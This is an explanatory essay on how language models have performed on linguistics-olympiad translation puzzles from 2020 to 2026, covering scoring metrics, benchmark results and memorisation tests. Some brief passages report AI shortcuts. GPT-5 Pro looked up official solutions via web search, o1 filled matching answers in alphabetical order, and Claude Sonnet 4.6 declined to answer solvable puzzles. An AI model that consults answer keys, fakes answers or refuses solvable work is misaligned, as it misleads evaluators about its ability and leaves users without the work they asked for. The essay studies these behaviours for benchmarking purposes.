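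Popović designed chrF to judge ordinary translations, and tested it against human rankings of the output of translation systems in seven languages, six of them European. Agreement was good for whole systems. For single sentences translated out of English, the best version of chrF reached a rank correlation of 0.33, which means it agreed with the human judge in about two out of three comparisons. In ordinary translation, an answer that shares most of the letters of a good translation is usually nearly right. Shared letters are weaker evidence in a puzzle, because the solver can see most of them from the start.

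Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. Popović's "CHRF3" gives recall three times the weight of precision, whereas the 3 in Şahin and colleagues' "ChrF-3" seems to be the length of the character sequences.

### The 2020 baselines

Şahin and colleagues tested five kinds of system:

- **Random words.** For each word of the question, the program picks any word from the puzzle's vocabulary in the other language.
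- **FastAlign.** This tool estimates from the examples which words correspond to each other. Şahin and colleagues made a small dictionary from its output and looked up each word of the question in it.
- **Phrase-based statistical translation.** This was the standard method before neural networks. The program learns translations for short sequences of words and then looks for a combination that reads well in the target language.
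- **Transformer.** This was a very small neural network, trained from scratch on the puzzle's examples. For comparison with today's models, it had one layer to read the question and one to write the answer.
- **Transformer with RoBERTa.** This was the same kind of network combined with RoBERTa, the pretrained model of English.

The results were as follows, in percent for exact match and on a scale of 0 to 100 for chrF:

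| System | Exact match, into the puzzle language | chrF, into the puzzle language | Exact match, into English | chrF, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.0 | 29.9 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| FastAlign | 0.5 | 35.0 | 0.4 | 20.4 |
| Phrase-based | 3.0 | 36.2 | 3.4 | 44.1 |
| Transformer | 0.0 | 29.1 | 1.3 | 35.0 |
| Transformer with RoBERTa | 0.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 34.9 |

The phrase-based system scored best in both directions, but it got few answers right. Its 3.4% on questions that ask for English amounts to fewer than ten correct answers, since the collection has only about 280 such questions.

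In translation into the puzzle language, random words scored slightly higher on chrF than the Transformer and ten points higher than the Transformer with RoBERTa. Şahin and colleagues took this as a sign that chrF is unreliable for puzzles. Words in a puzzle language often share prefixes, suffixes or stems even when their meanings are very different, so a random word will often overlap with the right one. For example, the Chickasaw words *lhiyohli*, *lhiyohlili* and *salhiyohli* share eight letters.

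The two simplest systems had almost no chance of an exact match on any puzzle when translating into the puzzle language. The random program wrote one word for every English word, and FastAlign's dictionary worked in much the same way, but the correct answer usually has fewer words. "The cat stinks", for example, is *Kowi'at shoha*. Neither system could build a word that was missing from the examples, such as *holloli*. The Transformer could in principle, because it worked with pieces of words.

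On the Chickasaw puzzle, Şahin and colleagues thought the Transformer did much better than the phrase-based system, because it seemed to have learned the endings and only confused "cat" with "dog" and "love" with "chase". (They say it also swapped "cat" and "dog" in the first answer, but that sentence is about a man and a woman.) The phrase-based system left English words in its Chickasaw, translating "The man loves the woman" as *the the woman hattakã hollo*.

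The Transformer's answers read better, but only because it copied whole sentences from the examples. In the other direction, from Chickasaw to English, its output was fluent but had little to do with the source. For *Kowi'ã lhiyohlili* ("I chase the cat"), it wrote "the dog stinks". FastAlign gave "I chase (him/her)", which is much closer in meaning, although translating word by word is not evidence of understanding the grammar. None of the systems in this comparison got any of the six answers right.

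### What the failure showed

Şahin and colleagues concluded that systems that could reason about language were still far off. This may well have been true in 2020, but the scores are weak evidence for it.

One reason is that none of the tested systems was known to reason. To find out whether a test detects an ability, researchers need to try it on people who have the ability and people who lack it. School students solve the original puzzles, but Şahin and colleagues did not give their transcribed version to any students and score the answers by exact match, so nobody knew what score a solver that reasons would get. If a careful human solver had also lost many points, for example to a missing note or an unlisted synonym, the programs' low scores would have been weaker evidence that they could not reason.

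Scores this close to zero also cannot be used to rank the systems. Şahin and colleagues hoped that average exact match would work as a continuous scale, since the puzzles differ in difficulty and a better solver should get further. But three of the five systems got 0.0% into the puzzle language, where a system that had found half the rules would look the same as one that had found none. The small differences are not reliable either. On the puzzles they set aside for adjusting their systems, the Transformer got 2.2% into the puzzle language and the phrase-based system 0.0%, the reverse of the main result. The gain they mention from RoBERTa in translation into English, from 1.3% to 1.4%, is less than one answer out of about 280.

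Finally, the neural networks may have failed for lack of data. A student who starts the Chickasaw puzzle already speaks at least one language and knows that sentences have verbs and that words can have endings. The plain Transformer started with random weights and had to learn everything from about 16 pairs of short expressions. Such a network would probably do badly at most tasks, including ones that need no reasoning. To show that a lack of reasoning was the cause, researchers would need to show that the network can pass a second task that has equally few examples but can be solved by matching surface patterns. Şahin and colleagues did not include such a comparison.

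The results with RoBERTa also suggest that training was the problem. RoBERTa had been trained on a great deal of English, which should have helped with reading the questions, but the scores for translating into the puzzle language got worse. Şahin and colleagues believe that a huge network for reading and a tiny one for writing were very hard to train together. If so, these scores reflect an engineering difficulty, and we can learn little from them about the puzzles.

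### Programs that learn rules

Programs that search directly for rules are a useful comparison because they can learn from very few examples. In *Sample-efficient Linguistic Generalizations through Program Synthesis*, Vaduguru, Sathe and colleagues (2021) built one for olympiad problems in phonology, the part of grammar that deals with sounds. In program synthesis, a computer searches for a short program that turns given inputs into given outputs. Here the inputs and outputs are word forms, and the programs are sets of phonological rules.

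The researchers first have to define a small language for the computer to write its rules in. Vaduguru, Sathe and colleagues included conditions on a sound and on the sounds before and after it, and a way to negate a condition. Conditions like these could express the rule for the Wembawemba suffix "his/her/its", which is *-buk* after *m* and *-guk* after *ng*. The program did significantly better than the baselines. People can also read the rules it finds, so a researcher can check whether a right answer came from a right rule, whereas with a neural network like the 2020 Transformer, the researcher can only guess from the output.

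*Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022) used a related method on a larger scale. It combined program synthesis with Bayesian inference, which weighs possible explanations by their prior plausibility and how well they fit the data. The system produced readable models of how words change their form and sound in 70 datasets from 58 languages, and some of the models came close to human linguists' analyses.

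So a small number of examples does not prevent a computer from finding rules. Unlike the 2020 Transformer, these programs had linguistic concepts that their designers supplied. In *Stress Rules from Surface Forms*, Vaduguru, Sarthi and colleagues (2021) measured how much such concepts help a program learn which part of a word is stressed. The program did much better once it could tell consonants from vowels, and better still with information about syllables. Part of its success therefore came from knowledge its designers supplied. Students, in a way, also start with such knowledge, because they can already hear the difference between a consonant and a vowel.

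These results do not fill the gap in the 2020 study, because the problems involve sounds and word forms rather than sentence translation. A rule-learning program for *PuzzLing Machines* would also need concepts for word order, subjects and objects, and the meanings of English words. Şahin and colleagues considered this approach but thought the task would be hard to represent that way. They also wanted to encourage work on reasoning in statistical models rather than replace those models with hand-built rules.

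### The same puzzles in 2026

Later language models get many more answers exactly right. *DUET* reports results for three downloadable models on a corrected version of the benchmark. With an ordinary prompt, Gemma 4 31B got 66.9% of the answers exactly right, Qwen 3.6 27B got 53.9% and GPT-oss 120B got 51.3%. These figures cover both directions of translation and a slightly different set of puzzles, so the comparison with 3.4% is rough, but the improvement is clearly large.

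These scores show that the benchmark is not impossible, which the 2020 results had not shown, but they do not prove that the models reason, since the puzzles had been on the web for years and some of the languages are well known. Şahin and colleagues had presented the puzzles as a test of slow, deliberate thinking rather than fast association. In May 2020, when the benchmark was new, Jindřich Libovický wrote in the blog Machine Translation Weekly that he doubted translation needs such thinking, and asked what it would mean if a pretrained Transformer did well on the puzzles anyway. It could mean that the model can reason, or that association can solve more of the puzzles than their designers expected.

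On chrF, the same three models scored 90.3, 85.3 and 82.6. The best and the worst are about 16 points apart on exact match but only 8 on chrF, so the differences look smaller when wrong answers earn partial credit.

### Wrong answer keys and unreadable answers

Exact-match scores also depend on the quality of the accepted answers. In *PuzzLing Machines*, some were wrong or missing until *DUET* corrected them, so a solver could lose points for a right answer.

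The researchers also had to correct inconsistent symbols, such as quotation marks. This matters because many languages use an apostrophe as a letter. The Chickasaw word for "dog" contains one, and a computer treats the curly apostrophe in *ofi’at* and the straight one in *ofi'at* as different characters. Unless the scoring program allows for this, a model can solve the whole puzzle and still be marked wrong on every answer that contains the word.

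Faults like these hardly affect how we read the 2020 results, because no plausible number of wrong official answers would lower a good solver's score to 3.4%. They matter more as scores rise. If one official answer in twenty is wrong, a perfect solver scores 95%, and a difference of a few points between two strong models may depend on which one happened to give the same wrong answers as the key.

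The scoring program also has to find the answer in the model's response. Benchmarks usually ask for a fixed layout, such as one answer per line. Khouja and colleagues wanted to test reasoning rather than obedience to instructions, so they wrote rules to recover answers from badly formatted responses. If they still could not read an answer, they marked it wrong.

In the 2026 olympiad challenge, Sánchez and colleagues reported how often each model followed the required layout. Qwen 3.6 27B followed it in 64% of tasks when it answered directly and in 93% when it worked through the problem first. Its exact match score rose from 14.9% to 19.2%. Working through the problem may have improved its linguistic analysis, but the gain could have come entirely from more of its answers being readable.

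Other results from the challenge also suggest that layout matters. Ten teams submitted programs both with and without JSON, a strict data format that computers can read easily. Asking the model for JSON lowered their scores by an average of 4.7 points on the combined measure that Sánchez and colleagues calculate from chrF and exact match. The puzzles were the same either way, so the drop doesn't reflect their difficulty.

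Even strong models' scores depend on how a program reads their answers. In their main test, Sánchez and colleagues used a program to clean up the responses, for example by removing formatting marks, and Claude Opus 4.8 got a combined score of 75.1. In a separate experiment, they skipped this step and averaged three runs, and the same model got 60.1. The clean-up cannot explain all such differences, since GPT 5.6 Sol scored slightly higher without it (55.8 instead of 52.2), so some of the variation must come from the runs themselves.

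### Comparing automatic scores with a jury's marks

The 2026 challenge was the first chance to compare automatic scores with those of an olympiad jury. The combined score is the geometric mean, √(chrF × exact match). Sánchez and colleagues chose it because they expected chrF to be too high and exact match too low. The team that came first scored 31.6 on chrF and 12.4 on exact match, for a combined score of 19.8.

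Jury members then marked five systems' answers by the same rules as the students' papers, without knowing which system had produced which. At least two people marked each problem. Two of the systems were large commercial models, one combined four medium-sized models, and two were challenge entries, which had to run on a single small graphics processor within half an hour.

| System | Jury | Automatic | Automatic minus jury |
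|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 | −4.1 |
| Four medium-sized models combined | 20.3 | 33.5 | +13.2 |
| Challenge entry ranked 1st | 5.9 | 19.8 | +13.9 |
| Challenge entry ranked 11th | 2.5 | 14.6 | +12.1 |

Both methods put the five systems in the same order. This is reassuring, but the jury's marks for the top three are far apart, so almost any sensible measure would have ranked them correctly. The agreement does not show that the automatic score can rank two systems of similar strength.

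The size of the scores is less trustworthy. The automatic score was about 13 points too high for the three weaker systems and about 4 points too low for the two strongest. The jury found almost nothing of value in the challenge winner's work, but its automatic score of 19.8, more than three times the jury's mark, could suggest that it had solved a fifth of the olympiad.

Sánchez and colleagues give two reasons. First, the jury also marks explanations, so a strong system can earn points for a correct analysis even where its answers are wrong, while a weak system gets nothing for a meaningless one. Second, chrF was often between 23 and 53 on tasks that none of the ten leading teams solved, which they take to mean that the answers contained some correct parts. That may be true of the higher scores. But random words scored 29.9 in 2020, though on other puzzles and with other settings, so a score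 near the bottom of that range may not show that an answer was partly correct.

For each task, Sánchez and colleagues took the answer from whichever of the four models had the best automatic score, to find the highest score such a combination could reach. This method also favors the combined system, because it tends to select answers that the automatic score overrates. Some of the 13 extra points were therefore to be expected.

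Exact match alone would have been closer to the jury's marks for the weaker systems. The challenge winner scored 12.4 on exact match and 5.9 from the jury, and the combined system scored 23.2 and 20.3. But exact match would have been further off for the strong systems. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 68.1, 11 points below the jury, and Gemini 3.6 Flash a score of 45.0, 15 points below. The jury can see when a wrong answer is partly right for good reasons, as a strong system's often are. Near misses from weak systems are more often copied from the puzzle.

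The small difference for Claude Opus 4.8 also hides larger ones. Its scores on the five problems, each named after its language, were:

| Problem | Jury | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Yup'ik | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| Yélî Dnye | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Iquito | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Sakurabiat | 19.0 | 23.2 |
| Komnzo | 16.0 | 9.2 |

The two scores differ by 3 to 7 points on every problem, partly because they weight the problems differently. The jury gives at most 20 points for a problem, while the automatic score counts every task equally, so a problem with many tasks can contribute more than 20, as the one on Sakurabiat did. Most of these differences cancel out in the total, so the totals for the two strongest systems may be close to the jury's partly by luck, and another set of five problems could produce a larger gap.

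## Language models on unaltered puzzles, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, a general-purpose language model could answer about a third of the questions that almost every system had failed to answer in 2020. The table below lists the main results since then. In each case the model received the puzzle in its original spelling, with all its examples.

| Year | Model | Puzzles | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
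| 2023 | GPT-4 | *PuzzLing Machines*, 86 puzzles | answers exactly right | 33.8% |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | *Linguini*, 160 problems | answers exactly right | 24.05% |
| 2025 | o1 | LingOly, 90 UK puzzles | puzzles solved perfectly | 19 of 90 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | part of one international team problem | matches right | 8 of 98 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 UK puzzles | exact match, averaged over puzzles | 73.0% |
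| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | five new international problems | jury's marks | 79.5 of 100 |

These scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers counted right answers in different ways and the puzzles range from beginners' exercises at a national contest to the problems that decide medals at the international olympiad. GPT-4's score varied widely with the choice of puzzles, from 33.8% on *PuzzLing Machines* to 6.4% on *Linguini*, for which Sánchez and colleagues used international olympiad problems.

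### GPT-4 and the models of 2024

*Probing Large Language Models in Reasoning and Translating Complex Linguistic Puzzles* tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, using the benchmark's online scoring program. GPT-4 scored 33.8% with a plain prompt and between 31% and 32% with two more elaborate ones. The best system of 2020 had scored about 3%. In translation into the puzzle language, GPT-4's chrF was 75.6, about twice the best score of 2020.

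The same researchers gave GPT-4 another 28 puzzles from the British and North American olympiads, and it got 21.7% of the answers exactly right. The score fell to 10.3% when they averaged within each language first, so that every language counted equally. GPT-4 had therefore done best on the puzzles with the most questions.

*Linguini* reported results for 13 models in September 2024. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, scored highest at 24.05%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at most about 15%, and the best model with downloadable weights, Llama 3 70B, scored 8.84%. In the abstract of the later conference version, every model is still below 25%.

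That limit no longer holds. In 2026, Sánchez and colleagues ran newer models on *Linguini* while preparing for the IOL-AI Challenge. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scored 33.8% on exact match, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash 33.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 26.9%. This looks like little progress for two years, and Claude Opus 4.8 seems hardly better than Claude 3 Opus.

However, the 2024 and 2026 scores seem to count different things. The 2024 score of 24.05% equals 215 out of 894, and 894 is the number of questions in *Linguini*. The 2026 scores are all multiples of 1/160 (Claude Opus 4.8's is 43/160), and *Linguini* groups its questions into 160 problems. A model in 2026 apparently had to get every answer in a problem right to get any credit for it. A model that got nine out of ten answers right in every problem would score 90% by the first method and zero by the second, so the newer models' lead is probably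 much larger than the difference in percentages.

### o1 and the UK puzzles

*LINGOLY*, the paper that introduced the 2024 LingOly benchmark, sorts UK olympiad problems into five levels of human difficulty, from Breakthrough (the easiest) to Round 2 (the hardest). Claude 3 Opus had the best exact-match score of the models first tested on the benchmark. OpenAI then released o1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, Majmudar and Filatova (2025) compared o1 with Claude 3 Opus and with the average marks of the students who had taken the contest. The table gives their results, in percent, for morphology (how words are built) and syntax (how sentences are built).

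| Level | Morphology: students | Claude 3 Opus | o1 | Syntax: students | Claude 3 Opus | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 44 | 92 | 89 | 46 | no result | 98 |
| Foundation | 47 | 46 | 71 | 53 | 81 | 81 |
| Intermediate | 54 | 45 | 67 | 61 | 55 | 76 |
| Advanced | 48 | 50 | 67 | 42 | 59 | 66 |
| Round 2 | 44 | 25 | 49 | 47 | 30 | 51 |

In both topics, o1 scored above the students' average at every level, though only narrowly in Round 2. The students' averages hardly change from level to level, presumably because stronger students sit the harder papers. The models took all five papers, and their scores drop as the puzzles get harder.

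Majmudar and Filatova slightly overstate o1's performance when they conclude that it outperforms people at every difficulty level in all topics except writing systems. In Round 2, o1 scored 31% on phonology, where students averaged 37%, and 2% on puzzles about compound words, where students averaged 16%, although there were only two puzzles of that kind. The researchers had to give the models the writing-system puzzles as images. On the five hardest of these, o1 scored 24.5% and students 45.2%, but o1 may have failed to read the symbols rather than to work out the system.

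The 19 puzzles that o1 solved perfectly were mainly in well-known languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. Majmudar and Filatova believe that o1 owed these scores to the large amount of text available in such languages, and they ask whether it had solved the puzzles or simply translated the sentences. But 15 of the 19 came from the three easier levels. If puzzle writers tend to use familiar languages for beginners, o1 could have done well on these puzzles because they were easy.

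A puzzle in Afrihili helps to separate the two explanations. Afrihili was invented as a common language for Africa, and it has regular grammar and few texts. Students averaged 89% on the puzzle, so it was not hard for people, but o1 scored 48%. We would expect this gap if o1 relied on language knowledge, but this is only one puzzle.

In another case o1 clearly used knowledge from outside the puzzle, and lost a point by doing so. A 2015 problem gives place names in the Georgian alphabet, and the solver has to work out the letters. One of the words spells *Sakartvelo*, the Georgian name for the country. GPT-4o gave that answer, but o1 answered "Georgia", which is a correct translation that nobody could get from the letters. Majmudar and Filatova then wrote a similar puzzle with Greek place names in capitals and asked for *ΕΛΛΑΔΑ*. o1 answered *Elláda* and noted that this is the modern Greek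 word for Greece. It also marked the stressed vowel, although nothing in the puzzle shows where the stress falls.

At the other extreme, o1 scored zero on a puzzle in Maonan that requires noticing that some words differ for males and females. It also did badly on puzzles in Wik-Mungkan (1,650 speakers) and Ngkolmpu (about 100 speakers). These were all matching puzzles, and o1 had put its answers in alphabetical or numerical order, as it did in five puzzles altogether. Majmudar and Filatova gave such answers zero even when a few matches happened to be right, because the answers evidently did not come from working through the puzzle.

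### Before the challenge

Soon after the 2025 International Linguistics Olympiad ended in late July, the blogger yongzx tested GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's most capable public model, on the contest's team problem, which was about Camling, a language of Nepal. *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* (2025) uses only the first two parts, which ask solvers to match items, because lettered answers are easy to check. GPT-5 Pro got 8 of 98 right.

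With web access, the same model did very well without solving the puzzle from the examples. It looked up tables of verb endings in a description of the language, and in one response it wrote "Verified against the official IOL 2025 Team Contest solutions". Anyone testing a model on a published puzzle therefore has to switch off web search, which GPT-5 Pro used by default.

yongzx concluded that GPT-5 Pro had no chance of a gold medal and probably none of a bronze. The test was too small to support so firm a prediction. It covered part of one problem, which the olympiad sets for four students working together, and medals for individuals depend on five other problems. The model also had to read the puzzle from screenshots. yongzx had checked that this worked with problems from the 2025 mathematics olympiad, of which GPT-5 Pro solved three out of six, but a misread accent or letter matters more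 in a list of Camling verbs. Still, 8 out of 98 is a very low score, and may be close to what random matching would give.

Garnham and Shareghi, in *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?*, also report that state-of-the-art models did poorly, but suggest that the benchmarks may understate how well the models can reason.

Results from 2026 were mixed. Majmudar and Filatova gave three new models the complete versions of their 53 UK puzzles before removing any examples. They told the models to answer "N/A" if a puzzle did not contain enough information. The table scores unanswered puzzles as zero in one column and excludes them in the other.

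| | Unanswered puzzles count as zero | Answered puzzles only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 39.7% |

Students had averaged 48.4% on the same puzzles, so only Gemini did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no answers to 13 of the 53 puzzles, though all are solvable, so its low score partly reflects how it responded to the instruction to abstain. Majmudar and Filatova used each model's default settings and did not test longer-reasoning modes, which might have improved the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 53 puzzles are on the web with their solutions, which could have helped any of the three models.

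### The IOL-AI Challenge

The strongest results so far come from the IOL-AI Challenge, which Sánchez and colleagues organised with members of the olympiad's jury. They used the five problems of the 2026 individual contest, which took place in Bucharest from July 26 to August 2:

| Language | Where people speak it | What the solver has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Central Alaskan Yup'ik | southwestern Alaska | sounds and spelling |
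| Yélî Dnye | Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea | how color terms are formed |
| Iquito | Peru | sentence structure |
| Sakurabiat | Brazil | words for relatives |
| Komnzo | Papua New Guinea | verb forms |

Of the five problems, only those on Iquito and Komnzo are Rosetta Stone puzzles, while those on Yélî Dnye and Sakurabiat are matching puzzles. The organisers divided the problems into 14 translation, fill-in-the-blank or matching tasks, and turned pictures and diagrams into text.

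The challenge had two parts. In the open competition, teams sent in programs that had to solve all the problems within 30 minutes (students have six hours) on a single Nvidia T4, a small graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The organisers set these limits to encourage work on small models that anyone can run. In the month before the olympiad, 46 teams sent in 731 entries, of which 590 ran successfully. The organisers also tested larger models without these limits. They describe 15 of these models, and their results include two more.

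The table gives the exact-match and combined automatic scores for some of these systems.

| System | Type | Exact match | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | commercial | 68.1 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | commercial | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | commercial | 43.1 | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | large open model | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | large open model | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | medium-sized open model | 30.9 | 39.8 |
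| Gemma 4 31B | medium-sized open model | 14.6 | 23.2 |
| Winning entry | small model, within the limits | 12.4 | 19.8 |
| Organisers' best example program | small model, within the limits | 4.5 | 9.4 |

The commercial models lead, but size does not explain how the other models rank. Qwen 3.8 27B scored higher than five of the eight large open models. The winning entry used the same small model as the organisers' example program but scored twice as high, mostly because it handled the model's output better. Small differences in score mean little, since the entries ranked first and fifth ran scripts that differed only in whitespace, yet their combined scores were 19.8 and 16.7.

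In *DUET*, Gemma 4 31B got 66.9% of the answers in the corrected *PuzzLing Machines* exactly right, but here it got 14.6%. Memorisation could explain part of the gap, but the international olympiad's problems are also harder than many in *PuzzLing Machines*, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

### Medals

The jury gave 79.5 points to Claude Opus 4.8, well above the 70.0 needed for a gold medal, and only three of the 255 contestants scored higher. Gemini 3.6 Flash received 60.5, just above the 58.4 needed for silver. The International Linguistics Olympiad awarded 14 gold and 30 silver medals, according to its *Bucharest 2026* (2026).

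The other three systems that the jury marked scored far below a medal. An honorable mention required 35.3 points, roughly the median contestant's score. The combination of four medium-sized models received 20.3, and the two entries from the open competition would have been among the bottom 5% of contestants. The jury marked no other entries from that competition, so another one could have deserved a higher score. However, Sánchez and colleagues had read the explanations in the leading entries and found that many were templates or meaningless repetition.

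The single set of answers from Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have been typical of the model. Before its format was cleaned up, the set had a combined score of 61.0, close to the model's average of 60.1 over three other runs. The choice of problems is a larger source of uncertainty. The model received 19 points out of 20 for the Sakurabiat problem and 10.5 for the Yélî Dnye problem, so it might have missed the gold medal in a contest with two or three problems like the one on Yélî Dnye.

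The result is also not an upper limit for the models of 2026. Sánchez and colleagues left out Anthropic's Fable 5 because its terms required Anthropic to keep the data, which would have disclosed secret problems. Companies have released stronger models since August, but nobody seems to have published any of their scores on linguistics olympiad problems.

### Into Komnzo and out of it

The Komnzo problem asks for translations between Komnzo and English in both directions. For the ten leading entries in the open competition, translation from Komnzo into English was the best-solved task, but all ten scored zero on translation from English into Komnzo. Larger models also did poorly at writing Komnzo, with an average combined score of about 28.5%, and even those that translated well into English scored low.

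Sánchez and colleagues infer that the teams' programs could analyze Komnzo verbs well enough to understand them but not to form them. This is plausible, because understanding a word often takes less grammar than writing it. In the Chickasaw puzzle, a solver who recognizes *hollo* in *sahollo* and has seen *sa-* in one other word can guess "she/he loves me". To write *sahollo*, the solver has to choose *sa-* and put it at the front. Longer verbs have more pieces to choose and order, and a single mistake makes the whole word wrong. A model translating into English can also use its training in English to rule out sentences that don't make sense.

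For the same reason, a correct translation into English is weaker evidence of induction. The jury's marks support this, as it gave each of the two competition entries it read half a point out of 20 for the whole Komnzo problem, including the translations into English. The programs may have learned a few word meanings and guessed the rest.

By automatic scoring, the commercial models failed the translation from Komnzo, on which several open models did fairly well. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 received 16 points out of 20 from the jury for the problem, which would be hard to earn without understanding the verbs. The task asks for each sentence "in all possible ways", so one item may need several translations, and a program that compares strings can easily mark such a list wrong if the model sets it out differently from the official solution. If that happened here, the automatic scores exaggerate the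 commercial models' trouble translating from Komnzo. Such scoring errors would not explain the zeros for writing Komnzo in the open competition, since the half-point marks show that those entries had barely started on the grammar.

### What new problems rule out

In 2020, Şahin and colleagues concluded that systems able to reason about language were far off. In 2025, yongzx concluded that mathematical reasoning does not readily carry over to linguistic puzzles, and wrote that solving the olympiad's problems unaided would be a milestone for a model. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a gold-medal score about a year later.

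The earlier observations still stand. The small Transformer of 2020 could not solve the puzzles, and GPT-5 Pro got only 8 out of 98 matches right. But each low score describes one system tested in one way, and both conclusions went further than that. The 2025 and 2026 results are also hard to compare directly, because one test used screenshots of part of a team problem and the other used text versions of five individual problems. Some of the jump from GPT-5 Pro's score to a gold medal may come from these differences rather than from better models.

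Unlike every earlier high score, the 2026 result cannot be explained by memorised answers, because the answers were unpublished. Claude Opus 4.8 must have produced its correct forms of Komnzo verbs in some other way.

The models may have already known something about the languages. English Wikipedia has a short article on each of the five, and those on Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye and Sakurabiat describe some of the grammar. If such knowledge had decided the results, though, we would expect the best-documented languages to be the easiest. Yup'ik fits this expectation, but the models did worst on Yélî Dnye, which has one of the two most detailed articles, and very well on Sakurabiat, which has about 13 speakers. Sánchez and colleagues also found that removing the languages' names and background information lowered scores only slightly, on average.

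Testing a model on new problems also doesn't show how much it has trained on similar ones. The olympiad has published its problems and solutions since 2003, and national contests have published many more. The languages change from year to year, but many problems cover the same subjects, such as words for relatives, numbers or verb endings. A model trained on hundreds of worked solutions may have learned that words for relatives often depend on whether someone is older or younger, or on the mother's or father's side. It would then start the Sakurabiat problem with likely distinctions to check for.

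Some teams in the open competition trained their small models on past puzzles and gained nothing by it. This result is weak evidence about the commercial models, which are far larger and whose makers do not disclose their training data. Sánchez and colleagues could not check whether any of these companies had trained on linguistic puzzles.

Practice differs from memorisation, and it would be odd to hold it against the model when students prepare for the olympiad in the same way. A solver who knows what kinds of rules to expect must still use induction to find out which ones hold in Sakurabiat. But practice does limit what can be concluded from the medal. Sánchez and colleagues call the puzzles a true test of a model's reasoning because the solver has to infer an unfamiliar system from the data. A model could do this very well when the system is a human language and an olympiad author has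 chosen the examples, but much less well when the data are of another kind or nobody has made sure that they are sufficient.

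## Removing what a model may already know

New problems rule out memorised answers, but a model may still know something about the puzzle language. To make such knowledge useless, researchers have left out the examples, respelled the puzzle language and deleted its name. If a model's score then falls, part of its original score may have come from prior knowledge. But these changes can also make a puzzle harder for other reasons.

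### Leaving out the examples

LingOly (2024) introduced the no-context test, in which a model gets the questions without the examples. Without the seven Chickasaw pairs, a model could not work out by reasoning that "The man loves the woman" is *Hattakat ihooã hollo*. A model that still gave this answer would have to know some Chickasaw or remember the puzzle. According to Khouja and colleagues, LingOly found signs of leakage even in languages with few texts.

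For LingOly-TOO, they gave the test to two models, using both original and respelled puzzles. The prompts kept each puzzle's introduction and all its questions. The table gives the exact-match scores, in percent:

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, respelled | Llama 3.3 70B, original | Llama 3.3 70B, respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
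| Digit | 13.9 | 16 | 8 | 19 | 11 |
| Single character | 14.0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Yes or no | 0.6 | 62 | 31 | 19 | 49 |
| Other | 71.6 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Some of the right answers must be lucky guesses, especially among the digits. The yes-or-no scores mean little because the original puzzles have only about six such answers. The last row is the most useful because it covers words and phrases that are hard to guess. GPT-4o got 7% of these right in the original spelling and 1% after respelling. One of its correct answers was *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*, "A doctor went to Wales", which it could produce because it was trained on Welsh text.

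Sánchez and colleagues ran the same test on *Linguini* with 13 models, and none scored above about 2% without the examples. Claude 3 Opus fell from 24.05% to 1.23%, or 11 correct answers out of 894, and GPT-4o fell from 14.65% to 1.45%. Sánchez and colleagues concluded that the languages and problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

That conclusion is too strong. *Linguini* includes problems on Turkish, Catalan, Basque and Georgian, which it describes as very likely to be in the training data. A model that knows a language may still score low without examples, because even a native speaker cannot answer some questions without them. In the 2026 challenge, which used *Linguini*'s format, the matching task on Yélî Dnye lists the words among the examples, so removing the examples leaves only a request for "the correct correspondences". A model may also need examples before it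 can use what it knows. If it knows Croatian, it may be unable to produce a Montenegrin sentence in the puzzle's spelling without examples, but may understand the examples at once.

A high score on the no-context test is good evidence of language knowledge or memorisation, but a low score doesn't show that a model solved the complete puzzle without either.

### Leaving out one example

Majmudar and Filatova changed their puzzles less drastically. They gave three models two versions of each of the 53 UK puzzles, one missing a randomly chosen example and the other missing the example with the highest damage score.

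Scores fell only slightly without the most important example. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 73.0% to 66.2%, GPT-5.4 from 42.5% to 40.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 31.3% to 29.3%. Small drops are expected because most of a puzzle's questions do not need the missing word. If two questions out of ten need it, the score can fall by at most 20 points.

The models could answer "N/A" when information was missing, but they rarely did. Of the 106 damaged puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on none that it had answered in the complete version, Gemini on two and Claude on 21. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so the loss of an important word does not explain why it abstained.

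Majmudar and Filatova then showed the models the original puzzles with their answers and asked whether a solver could still derive those answers from the damaged versions. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini judged a damaged version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original, and for seven of these it scored higher. Its score rose from 70% to 90% on a Cherokee puzzle and from 31% to 54% on a Karelian one.

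Majmudar and Filatova find these results hard to reconcile with deduction from the examples, and suggest recall from training as one possible explanation. But the results are weak evidence for recall. In the 14 puzzles where the score stayed the same, Gemini may have answered the affected question wrongly both times, or worked out the missing word from its parts. Recall does not explain the seven improvements, because a model that had memorized the answers could have used them on the complete puzzle too. The models attempted each version only once, so the improvements may just reflect variation between attempts. Running the complete puzzles several times would have shown how large that variation is.

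### How to respell a language
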